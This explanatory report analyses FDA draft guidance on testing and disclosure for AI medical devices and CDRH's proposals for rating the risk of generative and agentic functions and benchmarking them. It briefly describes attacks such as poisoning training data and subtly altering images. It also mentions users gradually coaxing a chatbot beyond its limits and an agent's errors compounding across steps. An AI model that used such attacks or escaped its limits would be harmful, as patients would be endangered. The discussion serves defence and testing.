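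How a company treats unclear cases can change its test results considerably. Suppose the test set has 200 collapsed lungs, of which the tool finds 184, and the radiologists were divided on ten of the 200. If the tool missed eight of those ten, excluding all ten would raise its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, from 92 percent to about 96 percent (182 of 190), even though the tool has not improved. The FDA asks the company to explain its policy for such cases, and the company should choose that policy before it sees the results.

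### Model description and development

Here the company describes the model's architecture, inputs, outputs and training methods, and explains how it chose the alert threshold. The FDA wants enough detail "to enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". Reviewers use this detail to look for likely limitations and sources of bias, and to decide what the performance tests need to cover.

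Many developers start with a model that someone else has trained. The FDA asks them to identify the dataset used in that training and explain how they obtained the model. The X-ray company can do this easily if it started from a model trained on a public image collection, but a company that builds on a commercial foundation model may be unable to if the supplier does not disclose its data. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), whose members include suppliers of such models, told the FDA that it was unclear whether the request applied to them.

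If the developers try several thresholds on the test data and keep the one that looks best, they have used those data for tuning, and the company needs a fresh test set.

### Validation

Performance validation shows how well the device works, and human factors testing shows whether people can use it safely. The company should finalize its protocol, success criteria and statistical analysis plan before starting the performance study. The FDA also asks which version of the model the company tested and whether that version differs from the one it will sell. These requirements guard against companies changing the model or the question after seeing the results, then reporting the better number.

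The tests a device needs depend on how people will use its output. In a standalone study, the company compares the tool's answers with the reference standard. In a reader study, radiologists interpret X-rays with and without the tool, and the company checks whether the tool helps them. According to the FDA, reader studies are usually the main evidence for imaging devices that aid clinical decisions. For a tool that only reorders a reading list, the company may rely more on standalone results, but it will probably need a reader study if it also wants to claim that the tool helps radiologists diagnose.

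If the company tests the X-ray tool at new hospitals and it finds 184 of 200 true cases, its overall sensitivity is 92 percent. Another 200 patients would have given a slightly different figure. The 95 percent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty and runs from about 87 to 95 percent.

The FDA generally does not accept a primary analysis based on the 92 percent alone. It describes comparing the lower end of the interval with a performance goal set in advance. The tool would meet a goal of 85 percent but miss a goal of 90 percent, even though its observed hit rate is above 90. At the same hit rate, the company would need roughly 870 true cases to bring the lower end up to 90 percent, so it needs to choose the sample size when it plans the study.

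The interval is also too narrow if the 200 cases are not independent. Four X-rays of one patient carry less information than X-rays of four patients, so the company has to account for this when it calculates the interval.

Thirty of the 200 cases are in patients over 80, and the tool finds 27 of them. That gives a sensitivity of 90 percent, close to the overall result, but the confidence interval runs from about 74 to 97 percent. The tool could work as well in these patients as in everyone else, or it could miss a quarter of their collapsed lungs.

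The FDA asks for reasonable numbers in each subgroup, but it expects enough to support a firm conclusion only when the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. The company can therefore report 27 out of 30 with its interval, but it should not advertise that the tool is equally accurate in patients over 80. To make that claim, it has to recruit more of them. The FDA's list of subgroups also includes sex, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment. A difference in accuracy between two brands of X-ray machine could matter as much as one between two groups of patients.

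**False alarms.** Suppose the tool's specificity is 90 percent, which means that it correctly leaves 90 percent of patients without a collapsed lung unflagged. In the hospitals that will use it, 2 percent of the patients X-rayed have the condition. Among 10,000 patients:

- 200 have a collapsed lung, and the tool flags 184 of them and misses 16.
- 9,800 do not, and the tool flags 980 of them by mistake.

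The tool raises 1,164 alarms, and 184 of them, about 16 percent, are true. This percentage, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common the condition is. Many test sets have a far higher share of patients with the disease than ordinary practice does, because collecting 200 cases at a prevalence of 2 percent would take about 10,000 X-rays. If the company tested 200 patients with a collapsed lung and 400 without, the tool would raise the same 184 true alarms but only 40 false ones, so 82 percent of its alarms would be true. Printing that figure in the labelling without adjusting for prevalence would badly mislead a hospital.

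An alarm that is right 16 percent of the time may still be acceptable if its intended use is sorting a reading list. A false alarm then means a radiologist reads a normal X-ray early and other patients wait a little longer. The same alarm would be dangerous if its intended use were diagnosis, because doctors might put in a chest tube on the strength of a false alarm. Radiologists may also stop paying attention to alarms that are usually wrong, and the company should cover that in its risk assessment.

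**Rejected images.** Some tools reject poor-quality images. This is sensible, but it can hide failures because the rejected images are often the difficult ones. Suppose the X-ray tool had also rejected 12 true cases that the company left out of its 200. In the worst case, all 12 count as misses, and sensitivity falls to 184 out of 212, about 87 percent. The FDA recommends doing this kind of worst-case analysis and reporting how many cases the tool rejected.

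### Performance monitoring plan

Patients, equipment and medical practice change after a device goes on sale, and its performance can change with them. The FDA suggests that a company describe in its submission how it will detect such changes, respond to them and tell users. The agency generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) unless the rules for that type of device require one. It may make monitoring a requirement for a new device type in a De Novo decision, and can make monitoring a condition of premarket approval. A company that relies on monitoring to control a risk should include its plan whichever route it uses.

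In the FDA's fictional example of a monitoring plan, software calculates the device's performance every six months and emails the hospital if the result is out of range, but the FDA does not explain how the software would learn which patients truly had the disease. The X-ray company would need to state where its final diagnoses will come from and what result would make it act. Device makers argue that their existing quality-system duties cover monitoring, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. If the company expects to update the model, it can also ask the FDA to authorize a change control plan.

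### Cybersecurity

An AI device needs the same security measures as any connected device, but it also has some weaknesses of its own. An attacker might corrupt the training data, extract private information from the model, or alter an X-ray slightly so that the tool misreads it. The FDA asks for at least malformed-input testing, which checks whether the software fails safely, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. It also asks how the company controls access to data and prevents leaks.

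A secure hospital network is not enough, because corrupted data may enter long before a hospital installs the product. One defence, training a model to withstand altered images, can lower its accuracy on ordinary ones, and the FDA asks companies to explain how they handled that trade-off. A company that adds such a defence after its main study may have to repeat the study.

### The public summary and what companies disclose

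The FDA publishes a summary for most authorized devices. It recommends that the summary for an AI device disclose the use of AI and describe the type of model, the development and test data, the demographics, the uncertainty of the results and any plans for updates. Companies may leave out trade secrets. Doctors, hospitals and patients often have little other information about how a company tested its device.

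Past summaries have often lacked details about clinical testing. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public documents for 903 authorized devices. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 percent) and an explicit statement that none had been done for 218 (24 percent). Of the 505, only 41 had a prospective study, which follows patients from the start instead of using old records, and 12 had a randomized one. Results by sex were available for 29 percent of the 505, and results by age group for 23 percent.

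These figures measure what companies disclosed, and a company may have done tests it did not publish. The law also does not require a clinical study for every 510(k). But a hospital choosing between two tools cannot use a subgroup analysis that the company did not publish.

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorized AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices, about 6 percent, accounted for 182 recalls, and 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. A recall can be a software correction and does not necessarily mean that the device injured anyone, and an observational study cannot show that more testing would have prevented the recalls. The timing is still concerning, because problems that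 surface within months are the ones that a realistic test before sale is most likely to catch.

The FDA's draft includes a complete fictional summary for a program that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". It is a helpful model for the level of detail, with results from 25,000 patients broken down by race, age, recording device and hospital, but it also contains mistakes that a reviewer should catch. The comparison with the predicate gives a sensitivity of 87 percent, which the fictional company obtained from data it used during development. It should give the 84 percent from the later clinical validation. The training data come from hospitals A and B, and the test sites are labeled A to E, so a reader cannot tell whether hospitals A and B supplied data for both training and testing.

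### Objections to the draft

The FDA received 46 comments on the draft, according to *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance on managing AI-enabled medical devices* (Eglovitch, 2025). The two main associations of device makers, the Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed) and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), wanted extensive revisions. MDMA asked for a second draft with a new comment period.

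Part of their complaint is that the draft repeats existing guidance. MDMA pointed out that the FDA already has guidance on labelling, cybersecurity, software validation, monitoring and human factors. Repetition wastes time, and it becomes a real problem when the agency revises only one document, because companies then have two conflicting official texts. The draft already cites sections of a quality system regulation that the FDA replaced with a new version in February 2026, although the agency promised to update those references.

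The argument for a single document is that AI affects all these topics. A start-up with good machine learning engineers and no regulatory department may not know that five other guidance documents exist, let alone how to apply them to a neural network. The FDA says it repeats some recommendations to help companies apply those documents to AI. A single document also shows how the topics connect, for example when a gap in the training data becomes a limitation to state in the labelling and a risk to monitor.

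MDMA has a good argument on cybersecurity, and the FDA could replace much of that section with a reference to its main cybersecurity guidance. The American College of Radiology found the same section too general and asked for controls matched to known attacks. MDMA's complaint about overlap is weaker for data management and model development. It did not name either among its examples, and these are the areas where AI differs most from ordinary software.

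AdvaMed and MDMA also objected to applying the same recommendations to every kind of AI. They want the FDA to limit the guidance to deep learning, meaning methods based on large neural networks, and to leave simpler models such as linear regression and decision trees to its general software guidance. The FDA acknowledges that many of the recommendations are especially relevant to deep learning. But a simple model can also look good because test data leaked into its training data, or do badly in patient groups missing from both. It would make more sense to ask less about a simple model's architecture but keep the requirements for independent test data.

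The Consumer Technology Association proposed scaling the requirements by risk, based on how much the model influences a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Both criteria come from the FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug development. Under this proposal, the requirements for the X-ray tool would depend on whether it sorts a reading list or makes a diagnosis.

CHPA (2025), which represents makers of over-the-counter products, doubted that consumers need detailed information about a device's training data to use it safely. It asked the FDA to say which recommendations do not apply to low-risk devices and to explain how companies can be open about their products without revealing trade secrets.

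Doctors' organizations were more favourable. The American Medical Association welcomed the proposed labelling and urged the FDA to finish the guidance, Eglovitch reported. AMIA (2025), an association of health informatics professionals, praised the approach but wanted clearer advice on algorithm updates and systems that keep learning. The radiologists wanted the FDA to go further on monitoring, and suggested that it could drop some reader studies before sale if monitoring afterwards was strong enough.

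Device makers still have reason to prefer imperfect guidance to none. In April 2025, the month its criticisms of the draft became public, AdvaMed also said that a halt in new AI guidance left companies with more risk, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *AdvaMed*.

### What the final version has to settle

Many developers most need to know what to submit about a foundation model that belongs to someone else. The Consumer Technology Association wants the FDA to rely more on the performance of the finished device and less on training data that the device maker may be unable to obtain. That is practical, but it makes the test set more important, and a company that does not know what the model was trained on cannot easily rule out that the training data included the test cases. The FDA could ask for newly collected test cases that cannot have been in the training data.

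The agency also has to decide how much of the final document applies to generative AI. In the Federal Register notice for the draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA asked whether the recommended documentation was adequate for emerging technology such as generative AI. It now plans separate guidance on generative devices and could answer most of that question there. But a generative device is also an AI-enabled device, so its maker would need to know which recommendations in each document apply.

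Companies with products already on the market need to know whether the final guidance will apply to them. CHPA asked the FDA to apply it only to new submissions and to exempt devices that do not need a 510(k). It agrees that a company changing its algorithm should supply the new information if the change needs a submission, but it does not think a security update should reopen questions about an unchanged model. This position seems reasonable, and the FDA could address it in a paragraph.

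The draft should be clearer about monitoring. At present, a 510(k) applicant may voluntarily include a monitoring plan, but doesn't know whether it will reduce the testing required before sale. If the FDA accepts the radiologists' proposal to replace some of that testing with monitoring, it should say how much monitoring would replace which study. Otherwise, companies will have little reason to offer more than the minimum.

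The FDA may also change its recommendations on bias for political reasons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the agency might revise the draft in light of President Trump's executive order on AI. Even if the FDA shortens its discussion of demographic groups, a device that misses collapsed lungs in older patients is still less effective. A company therefore takes a considerable risk if it drops its subgroup analysis in the hope that the final guidance will be less demanding.

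### What changes when the draft becomes final

Once the FDA publishes the final version, a reviewer who asks the X-ray company for results by type of machine can cite a settled recommendation. The company can also cite the document if a reviewer asks for something the FDA removed after reading the comments.

The FDA missed its original fiscal 2024 date for issuing the draft (King & Spalding, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, 2025), so a company with a study to run should not wait for the final version. Even late in the process, the company can rewrite its labelling or add a model card in a few weeks, but it cannot easily recruit more patients over 80 once its main study has closed, or restore the independence of a test set that its developers have already used. It makes sense to follow the draft now on data separation, reference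 standards, subgroups and the analysis plan, to raise any doubtful points with the FDA in a pre-submission, and to leave the format of the summary until the final text appears.

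## Rating the risk of a generative AI function

A chest X-ray tool that raises many false alarms can be acceptable for sorting the list of scans to be read but dangerous for diagnosis. A chatbot can shift between such different uses within one conversation, which makes its risk harder to rate. In the August 2026 discussion paper, CDRH suggests placing each generative function on a grid according to what it does and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output.

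This is only a suggestion. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that CDRH also asked commenters whether these are the right dimensions and what others it might add.

### The two axes

The activity axis starts with non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, which doesn't point users to a particular action. The next level is information that directs an action, such as a warning to seek emergency care. Further along, the software acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the far end it acts alone. The consequences axis runs from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes, so software that acts alone where a mistake could kill someone gets the highest rating.

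Innolitics has redrawn the grid with CDRH's own examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is rated low-risk, since a wrong suggestion usually leads to only a few more days of itching. Advising a patient on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is rated high-risk, as is advising on changes to basal insulin, the long-acting background dose. In both cases the software only produces text, but a patient who stays at home with a heart attack or takes far too much insulin can die.

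In two more examples, the software acts alone, so they differ only in their consequences. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is rated less risky than starting the orders for a thrombolytic, a clot-dissolving drug, in a stroke patient. A test has already confirmed the strep diagnosis, so the main remaining danger is something like an allergy. With the stroke, the software might mistake a bleed for a clot, and a thrombolytic could then be fatal.

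The strep prescription and the chest pain advice are harder to compare, because the prescription involves more autonomy but the advice involves worse consequences. CDRH can't rank them using only the principle that risk rises with both autonomy and severity. It must also decide how much weight to give each.

### Rules for placing a function

A company can't lower a function's risk rating by softening the wording of its outputs. Hall Render explains that CDRH sees directiveness as a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. For example, a chatbot that tells a patient her swollen calf looks like a blood clot and that clots need same-day treatment is in effect telling her to get treated that day, even if it adds a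 disclaimer.

The same output may also be rated riskier when its user is a patient, because patients are less able to recognize a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). CDRH raises a similar question about generalists. A dermatologist might reject an odd suggestion about a mole that a family doctor would follow. Even a specialist may be unable to check the output of some functions. A doctor can question a proposed diagnosis, but can't tell from a number alone whether software has misread a blood sample.

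CDRH would judge a conversation over its whole realistic course, according to Innolitics. A chat that starts with general information can drift into instructions, so a developer who rates only the first answer will underestimate the risk of many products. Limiting the assessment to realistic conversations keeps it manageable, since the developer doesn't have to rate every absurd conversation that someone could force.

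CDRH also counts needless escalation as a harm. Failing to send a patient to hospital can delay urgent care, but sending too many people there causes unnecessary treatment, uses up resources and makes patients anxious. Patients may also stop trusting the warnings. A developer therefore can't make a chatbot safe just by having it send everyone to the emergency department.

### A blood pressure chatbot, feature by feature

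Suppose a company makes a chatbot for patients with high blood pressure and adds features one at a time. CDRH has not published criteria for rating each feature's risk exactly, so the ratings below are a matter of judgement.

| Feature | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Answers general questions about blood pressure | Non-directive | Limited |
| Compares home readings with the doctor's target | Between non-directive and directing | Moderate |
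| Says whether a high reading needs emergency care | Directing | Severe |
| Tells the patient to change a dose | Directing | Serious, sometimes severe |
| Prepares a dose change for a clinician to approve | Supervised action | Serious, sometimes severe |
| Changes the prescription itself | Autonomous action | Serious, sometimes severe |

The general question-and-answer feature might not be a device. But a patient who asks what a blood pressure drug does may then mention feeling dizzy and ask about skipping tonight's tablet. If the chatbot replies that dizziness often passes after a missed dose, it has in effect given dosing advice. To keep the low rating, the company has to design the chatbot to stop before giving such advice and test that it does, rather than rely on a line in the manual.

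When a chatbot tells a patient that his home blood pressure readings average 152/94 and his doctor's target is 130/80, the information is personal and specific, even though the comparison looks like simple arithmetic. He may well draw a conclusion from it, and if the chatbot leaves out the worst readings, he may wrongly conclude that his treatment is working.

For the emergency feature, suppose 1,000 users record a blood pressure reading above 180/120 in a month, and 20 of them also have symptoms, such as chest pain or sudden weakness, that need emergency care. A chatbot that sends all 1,000 to hospital misses none of the 20 but also sends 980 people who did not need to go. If it waits for users to mention a symptom, it will send far fewer people but may miss some of the 20. The company has to measure both kinds of error and justify the balance between them.

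The dose features show a problem with the grid. Preparing a dose change for a clinician to approve is further along the activity axis than telling the patient to change the dose, because the software is acting rather than advising. But preparing the change is probably safer, because a clinician reads the proposal before anything happens, whereas a patient who gets direct advice may just take an extra tablet.

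CDRH could correct this by giving the direct advice a higher consequence rating because its user is a patient. That might produce the right order, but it would mix the likelihood of harm with its severity. A clinician makes it more likely that someone notices a wrong dose, but the dose does the same physical harm if no one does.

Once the chatbot changes prescriptions itself, that protection no longer applies. The company would then need strong evidence that the software chooses the right dose, identifies patients it should not treat, and stops when information is missing.

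### Agentic systems

An agentic system plans and carries out a task in several steps, often using outside tools such as a hospital's record system. An agentic function can be a medical device if, for example, it controls another device or takes clinically significant action. According to Hall Render, agentic systems used for care coordination, clinical documentation, patient outreach and workflow support may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

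CDRH asks whether these systems need additional evaluation and oversight, and how autonomy, tool use, human supervision and chains of related actions should affect the standards they must meet. Covington notes that CDRH does not propose a separate framework for them.

There are good reasons to think agents need more oversight. One is that even a low error rate at each step can add up over a whole task. The blood pressure company might build an agent that collects a patient's home readings, looks up the latest kidney test, chooses a dose, sends the prescription to a pharmacy and books a follow-up. If each of these five steps goes right 99 percent of the time and mistakes are independent, about one run in 20 will contain a mistake. With 20 steps, it would be nearly one in five. Many of these mistakes will be harmless, and the agent may catch some itself.

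Supervision can also be weaker than it appears, because a doctor may check the agent's last decision without checking the information behind it. A doctor who approves the prescription may see a dose that is sensible for someone with healthy kidneys. If the agent retrieved last year's kidney result, or another patient's, the doctor couldn't tell from the dose.

Rating the steps separately would understate this agent's risk. Looking up a test result and booking an appointment each seem minor, but a wrong test result can lead to a harmful prescription. The company should rate the whole chain by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, then look for the points where a person could still prevent that harm. A person can easily cancel an appointment after it is booked but would have to catch a harmful prescription before the patient takes the drug.

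Having a clinician approve the prescription once before it goes out, with the kidney result and its date in plain view, would probably protect patients better than requiring approval of every step. Approving every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, and busy people who face constant approval requests tend to click through them. CDRH's proposed tests for agents include checkpoints before irreversible actions.

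### Device classes and evidence

CDRH has not explained how a position on the grid relates to Class I, II or III, which Covington lists among the paper's main gaps. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, foundation model providers and health systems, does not want the grid to determine a device's class. It argues that the statute and existing regulations already govern classification and the choice of review route, and that the grid should inform only risk management and the evidence a company needs.

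Converting a product's grid position directly into a device class would be awkward because the review route depends partly on what the FDA has authorized before, which the grid does not measure. UpDoc gives patients insulin doses, much like one of CDRH's high-rated examples, but it qualified for the 510(k) route because it had a predicate. The comparison is imperfect because UpDoc's doses come from fixed rules, but a wrong insulin dose does the same harm either way. Even a low-rated product could need a De Novo request if it had no predicate.

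The Chamber therefore has the better legal argument, but Covington's practical complaint still stands. A company planning its budget needs to know roughly what a high rating will cost. CDRH says the amount of testing, monitoring and change control could depend on a device's risk, but not how much evidence it would expect for any part of the grid.

Innolitics tells companies that their intended-use statement "now has to say" how independently a function acts and how bad a wrong answer would be. That overstates the paper's authority, since the FDA says it sets out no expectations for evidence. Writing down both judgements will still help a company identify hazards and prepare questions for a pre-submission.

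Lenz raises a problem that comes before rating risk. A company normally defines what its device should do, then uses that definition to set the criteria for passing tests. CDRH does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary. The blood pressure company will struggle to rate the consequences of a wrong answer if it has not decided which answers would be wrong.

### How far the grid resembles ISO 14971

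Lenz compares the grid to the risk management standard ISO 14971, which considers both the probability and the severity of harm. The consequences axis corresponds to severity. Lenz argues that the other axis corresponds to probability, because more autonomous software has less human oversight, which makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm.

That is true if everything else stays the same, but autonomy is only one part of the probability. The chance that a wrong output harms a patient is roughly:

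chance of a wrong output × chance that nobody catches it × chance that acting on it causes harm

Less supervision raises the middle term, the chance that a mistake goes uncaught, but is a poor guide to the other terms. If an advice chatbot is wrong once in 100 answers and users catch half of its mistakes, 50 mistakes get through in 10,000 answers. An autonomous system that is wrong once in 2,000 decisions, with nobody to catch its mistakes, would let through five in 10,000. The autonomous system is further along the activity axis, but it exposes patients to a tenth as many uncaught mistakes.

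CDRH has a good reason to leave accuracy out of the grid. A company uses the grid to work out how much testing it needs, before it knows how often the device is wrong. If accuracy counted toward the rating, the company could use an untested claim of a low error rate to justify doing less testing. Leaving accuracy out causes trouble only if someone treats the initial rating as the risk of the finished product.

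ISO 14971 also covers harms that do not come from believing a wrong answer. For example, a blood pressure chatbot might go offline when a patient needs a warning, or expose private records. The company has to address these harms in its risk file even if the grid does not cover them. It also has to reassess each risk after adding safeguards, but a safeguard such as a better drug-interaction check may not change the function's position on the grid.

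This bears on an older disagreement about whether generative AI needs new rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, after the November 2024 advisory committee meeting, AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing methods were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said the agency should update its review pathways. AdvaMed has a point about risk rating, since companies could assess all these hazards under ISO 14971. The grid's rules on disclaimers and drifting conversations are still useful, because companies would otherwise have to work out how to apply a general standard to a chatbot.

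### What commenters want changed

The Chamber supports using the two axes but says companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. It accepts CDRH's view of disclaimers and asks for objective criteria for deciding when an output is directive. It also wants worked examples from different areas of medicine, including cases of too much and too little escalation.

More examples would help a great deal, as they do in the FDA's guidance on decision support. But the Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around categories instead of reducing risk, and objective criteria tend to create sharp boundaries. If an output counted as directive whenever it named a dose, some companies would soon build chatbots that describe doses without naming them. Examples that explain the reasoning behind each rating would be harder to exploit than a list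 of forbidden features.

The Chamber's related request that requirements rise gradually with risk works better for some kinds of evidence than others. CDRH could ask for more test cases as risk increases, but it must either require a prospective study or not, so some abrupt increases in burden are unavoidable. The agency could at least explain which risks would trigger them.

The Chamber objects to any presumption that patient-facing tools are riskier simply because patients use them. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate medication change. It argues that the rating should reflect how urgent the situation is and whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects care.

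This would be an improvement because it would directly address the safeguard that matters and give the blood pressure company credit for having a clinician approve doses. It would not help most chatbots that advise patients at home, because usually nobody qualified reads the advice first. CDRH's position is also weaker than a presumption, since Innolitics reports only that patient-facing functions "may" move up.

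The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The grid fits that principle, but so would many other ways of rating risk. A policy quoted in a 2026 AMA resolution goes further and bases oversight on "risk of harm and benefit", taking many factors into account. The grid covers only harm. For patients who rarely see a doctor, a blood pressure chatbot might be worth some risk, but a rating of its possible errors would not show that benefit.

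The FDA already weighs benefits against risks when it decides whether to authorize a device. Including benefits in the grid as well could let a company argue for less testing based on benefits it has not yet demonstrated. It makes more sense to base the testing on the possible harm and consider the benefits once there is evidence for them.

According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a reasonable response to any company that treats clinician supervision as a complete safeguard. The developer should have to show that clinicians have the time and information to catch errors. But hospitals still share responsibility because they decide how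 many approvals each clinician handles and whether clinicians are trained for the job.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices at the autonomous end of the grid, those that can perform a doctor's duties. The agency can probably review software that chooses a drug, but states regulate who may prescribe, so FDA authorization would not by itself let the software prescribe. A company whose chatbot changes prescriptions would need to satisfy both the FDA and the states where its patients live.

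## Testing a generative AI device before sale

In the August 2026 discussion paper, CDRH asks whether it could use a "competency-based approach" to assess generative AI devices, similar to how medical schools assess students. A company cannot test a blood pressure chatbot on every message a patient might type, just as a school cannot examine a student on every patient she will ever meet. Schools examine students on a sample of what a doctor needs to know, and the students then work under supervision before treating patients alone.

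A device would first go through benchmarking, which is non-clinical testing on prepared, reusable sets of tasks. Clinical confirmation would then test it under real or realistic clinical conditions. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) compares benchmarking to board exams and clinical confirmation to supervised practice.

### The proposals behind the idea

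CDRH cites three journal articles that propose something similar. The most concrete proposal is by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, published in JAMA in April 2026. It concerns AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case, according to the article's opening as reproduced in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026).

Bergman described the scheme to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients in a clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a license for a defined range of work in that setting, such as taking patient histories and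 recommending next steps. The license would last a year or two. Bergman and his coauthors want Congress to create a new federal office to run the scheme.

*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a looser proposal, made in JAMA Health Forum by Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. They would have generative AI pass certification exams, practice under expert clinicians as new doctors do, and recertify over time. They say physician certification is not a "literal blueprint", and they leave open whether the FDA or a new public-private board should be in charge.

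The third article, *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues, 2025), supports the analogy least. A summary by the researchers' institute, EKFZ for Digital Health's *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare*, describes regulating agents like medical professionals as a long-term option. The researchers thought voluntary alternative pathways and rules that adapt to real-world data were more realistic.

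CDRH has borrowed competency testing from these proposals, but not licensing. A device would still need authorization through one of the existing routes, and its competency results would be part of the evidence.

### Why the finished device takes the test

CDRH would evaluate the device that users get, "not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This matters because a company changes a model's behavior a great deal when it builds a product around it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists prompting, retrieval, guardrails, workflow design and the user interface among the things that shape a device's performance.

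A company can learn little about its own product from the model supplier's exam scores, because the product may behave differently from the model. The foundation model behind the blood pressure chatbot may recognize that a reading of 185/122 with chest pain is an emergency, but the chatbot may omit the warning if the company has instructed it to keep answers short and reassuring. It could also retrieve an outdated guideline, or put the right warning at the bottom of a long message where users won't see it. The product can also be safer than the model, for example if a fixed rule intercepts dangerous readings before the model answers.

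CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* describes a related proposal in which AI developers would get a license for the base model. This would avoid a lot of repeated testing if fifty companies build on the same model. CDRH's choice to test the product still seems right, because the product is what patients use and a test of the model would not reveal the failures above.

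### The ten benchmarking elements

CDRH divides benchmarking into ten elements, all of which Innolitics lists. A company would choose the ones that fit its device's intended use and risk. The sample tests here are hypothetical and written for the blood pressure chatbot.

| Group | Element | Sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies and escalating | A patient reports 184/122 and mentions three messages later that her speech is slurred. The chatbot should send her to emergency care at once. |
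| Safety | Staying within scope | A father begs for advice on his son's ear infection and gets angry. The chatbot should keep declining, but still answer his next question about blood pressure. |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | A patient of 85 asks what her target should be, on which guidelines differ. The chatbot should acknowledge the disagreement and refer her to her doctor. |
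| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | A patient taking lisinopril mentions that she is pregnant. The chatbot should recognize that the drug can harm the fetus and tell her to contact her clinician promptly. |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | A patient's readings have jumped. The chatbot should ask about missed tablets and new medicines before it offers an explanation. |
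| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | One of ten home readings is 12/80. The chatbot should query it instead of including it in the average. |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | People with limited reading skills read an answer and explain in their own words what they would do next. |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Testers describe one emergency in 20 different wordings and run each several times. The advice should stay the same. |
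| Generalizability | Performance in subgroups | Testers describe the same symptoms in several dialects and at several levels of literacy, then compare the rates of missed emergencies. |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | The pharmacy's system returns an error after the agent sends a prescription. The agent should check whether the order went through before sending another. |

CDRH treats needless escalation as a harm and would also count needless refusals as failures. A good test set therefore needs pairs of similar cases with different right answers. For example, a device should escalate when a patient's speech is slurred for no obvious reason, but not when it is slurred because she has just come back from the dentist with a numb mouth.

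Conversations are harder to test than single questions. CDRH wants to know how long a device takes to escalate as a situation develops, and whether a user can gradually persuade it to exceed its limits. A fixed list of messages cannot measure this, because the patient's next message depends on what the chatbot just asked, so the company needs a person or a program to play the patient. Wilson Sonsini notes that virtual patients could standardize and automate such tests, and that CDRH asks how companies should account for the differences between synthetic and real data.

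The problem is worse for agents. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 viewpoint article, argues that current benchmarks mainly test isolated predictions on static data, so they don't measure how one decision affects the next. To test whether an agent sends a duplicate prescription, the company has to build a mock pharmacy system that can return errors.

Broader products are also harder to benchmark. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* argues that performance measures are easier to identify for a narrow use than for a broad one. The blood pressure company can list most of the emergencies its chatbot should recognize, but a company with a chatbot for all of primary care would struggle to do the same.

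### Fixing the scoring rules in advance

According to Hall Render, CDRH envisions that companies would specify the scope of testing, methods, scoring rubrics, expert graders and acceptance criteria before testing begins. A rubric lists what a good answer must or must not contain. CDRH would want rubrics to be based on clinical guidelines or validated by experts.

For the patient with slurred speech, a rubric might require the chatbot to tell her to call an ambulance, forbid it to suggest waiting for another reading, and give extra points for plain wording. If mentioning the ambulance earned only two of ten points, a warm, clear and well-organized answer that left it out could score eight and still lead to her death. Telling her to call an ambulance therefore has to be a condition for passing. The same applies across the ten elements, because good communication cannot make up for missed strokes.

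The company must also decide how to score repeated runs of the same case. If the chatbot gives the right advice 95 percent of the time and the company runs the case five times, the chatbot has a 99.9 percent chance of being right in most of the runs but only a 77 percent chance of being right in all five. A company that chooses between these rules after seeing the results can make a mediocre product look excellent. The stricter rule makes more sense for an emergency, because a real patient would ask only once and could get one of the wrong answers.

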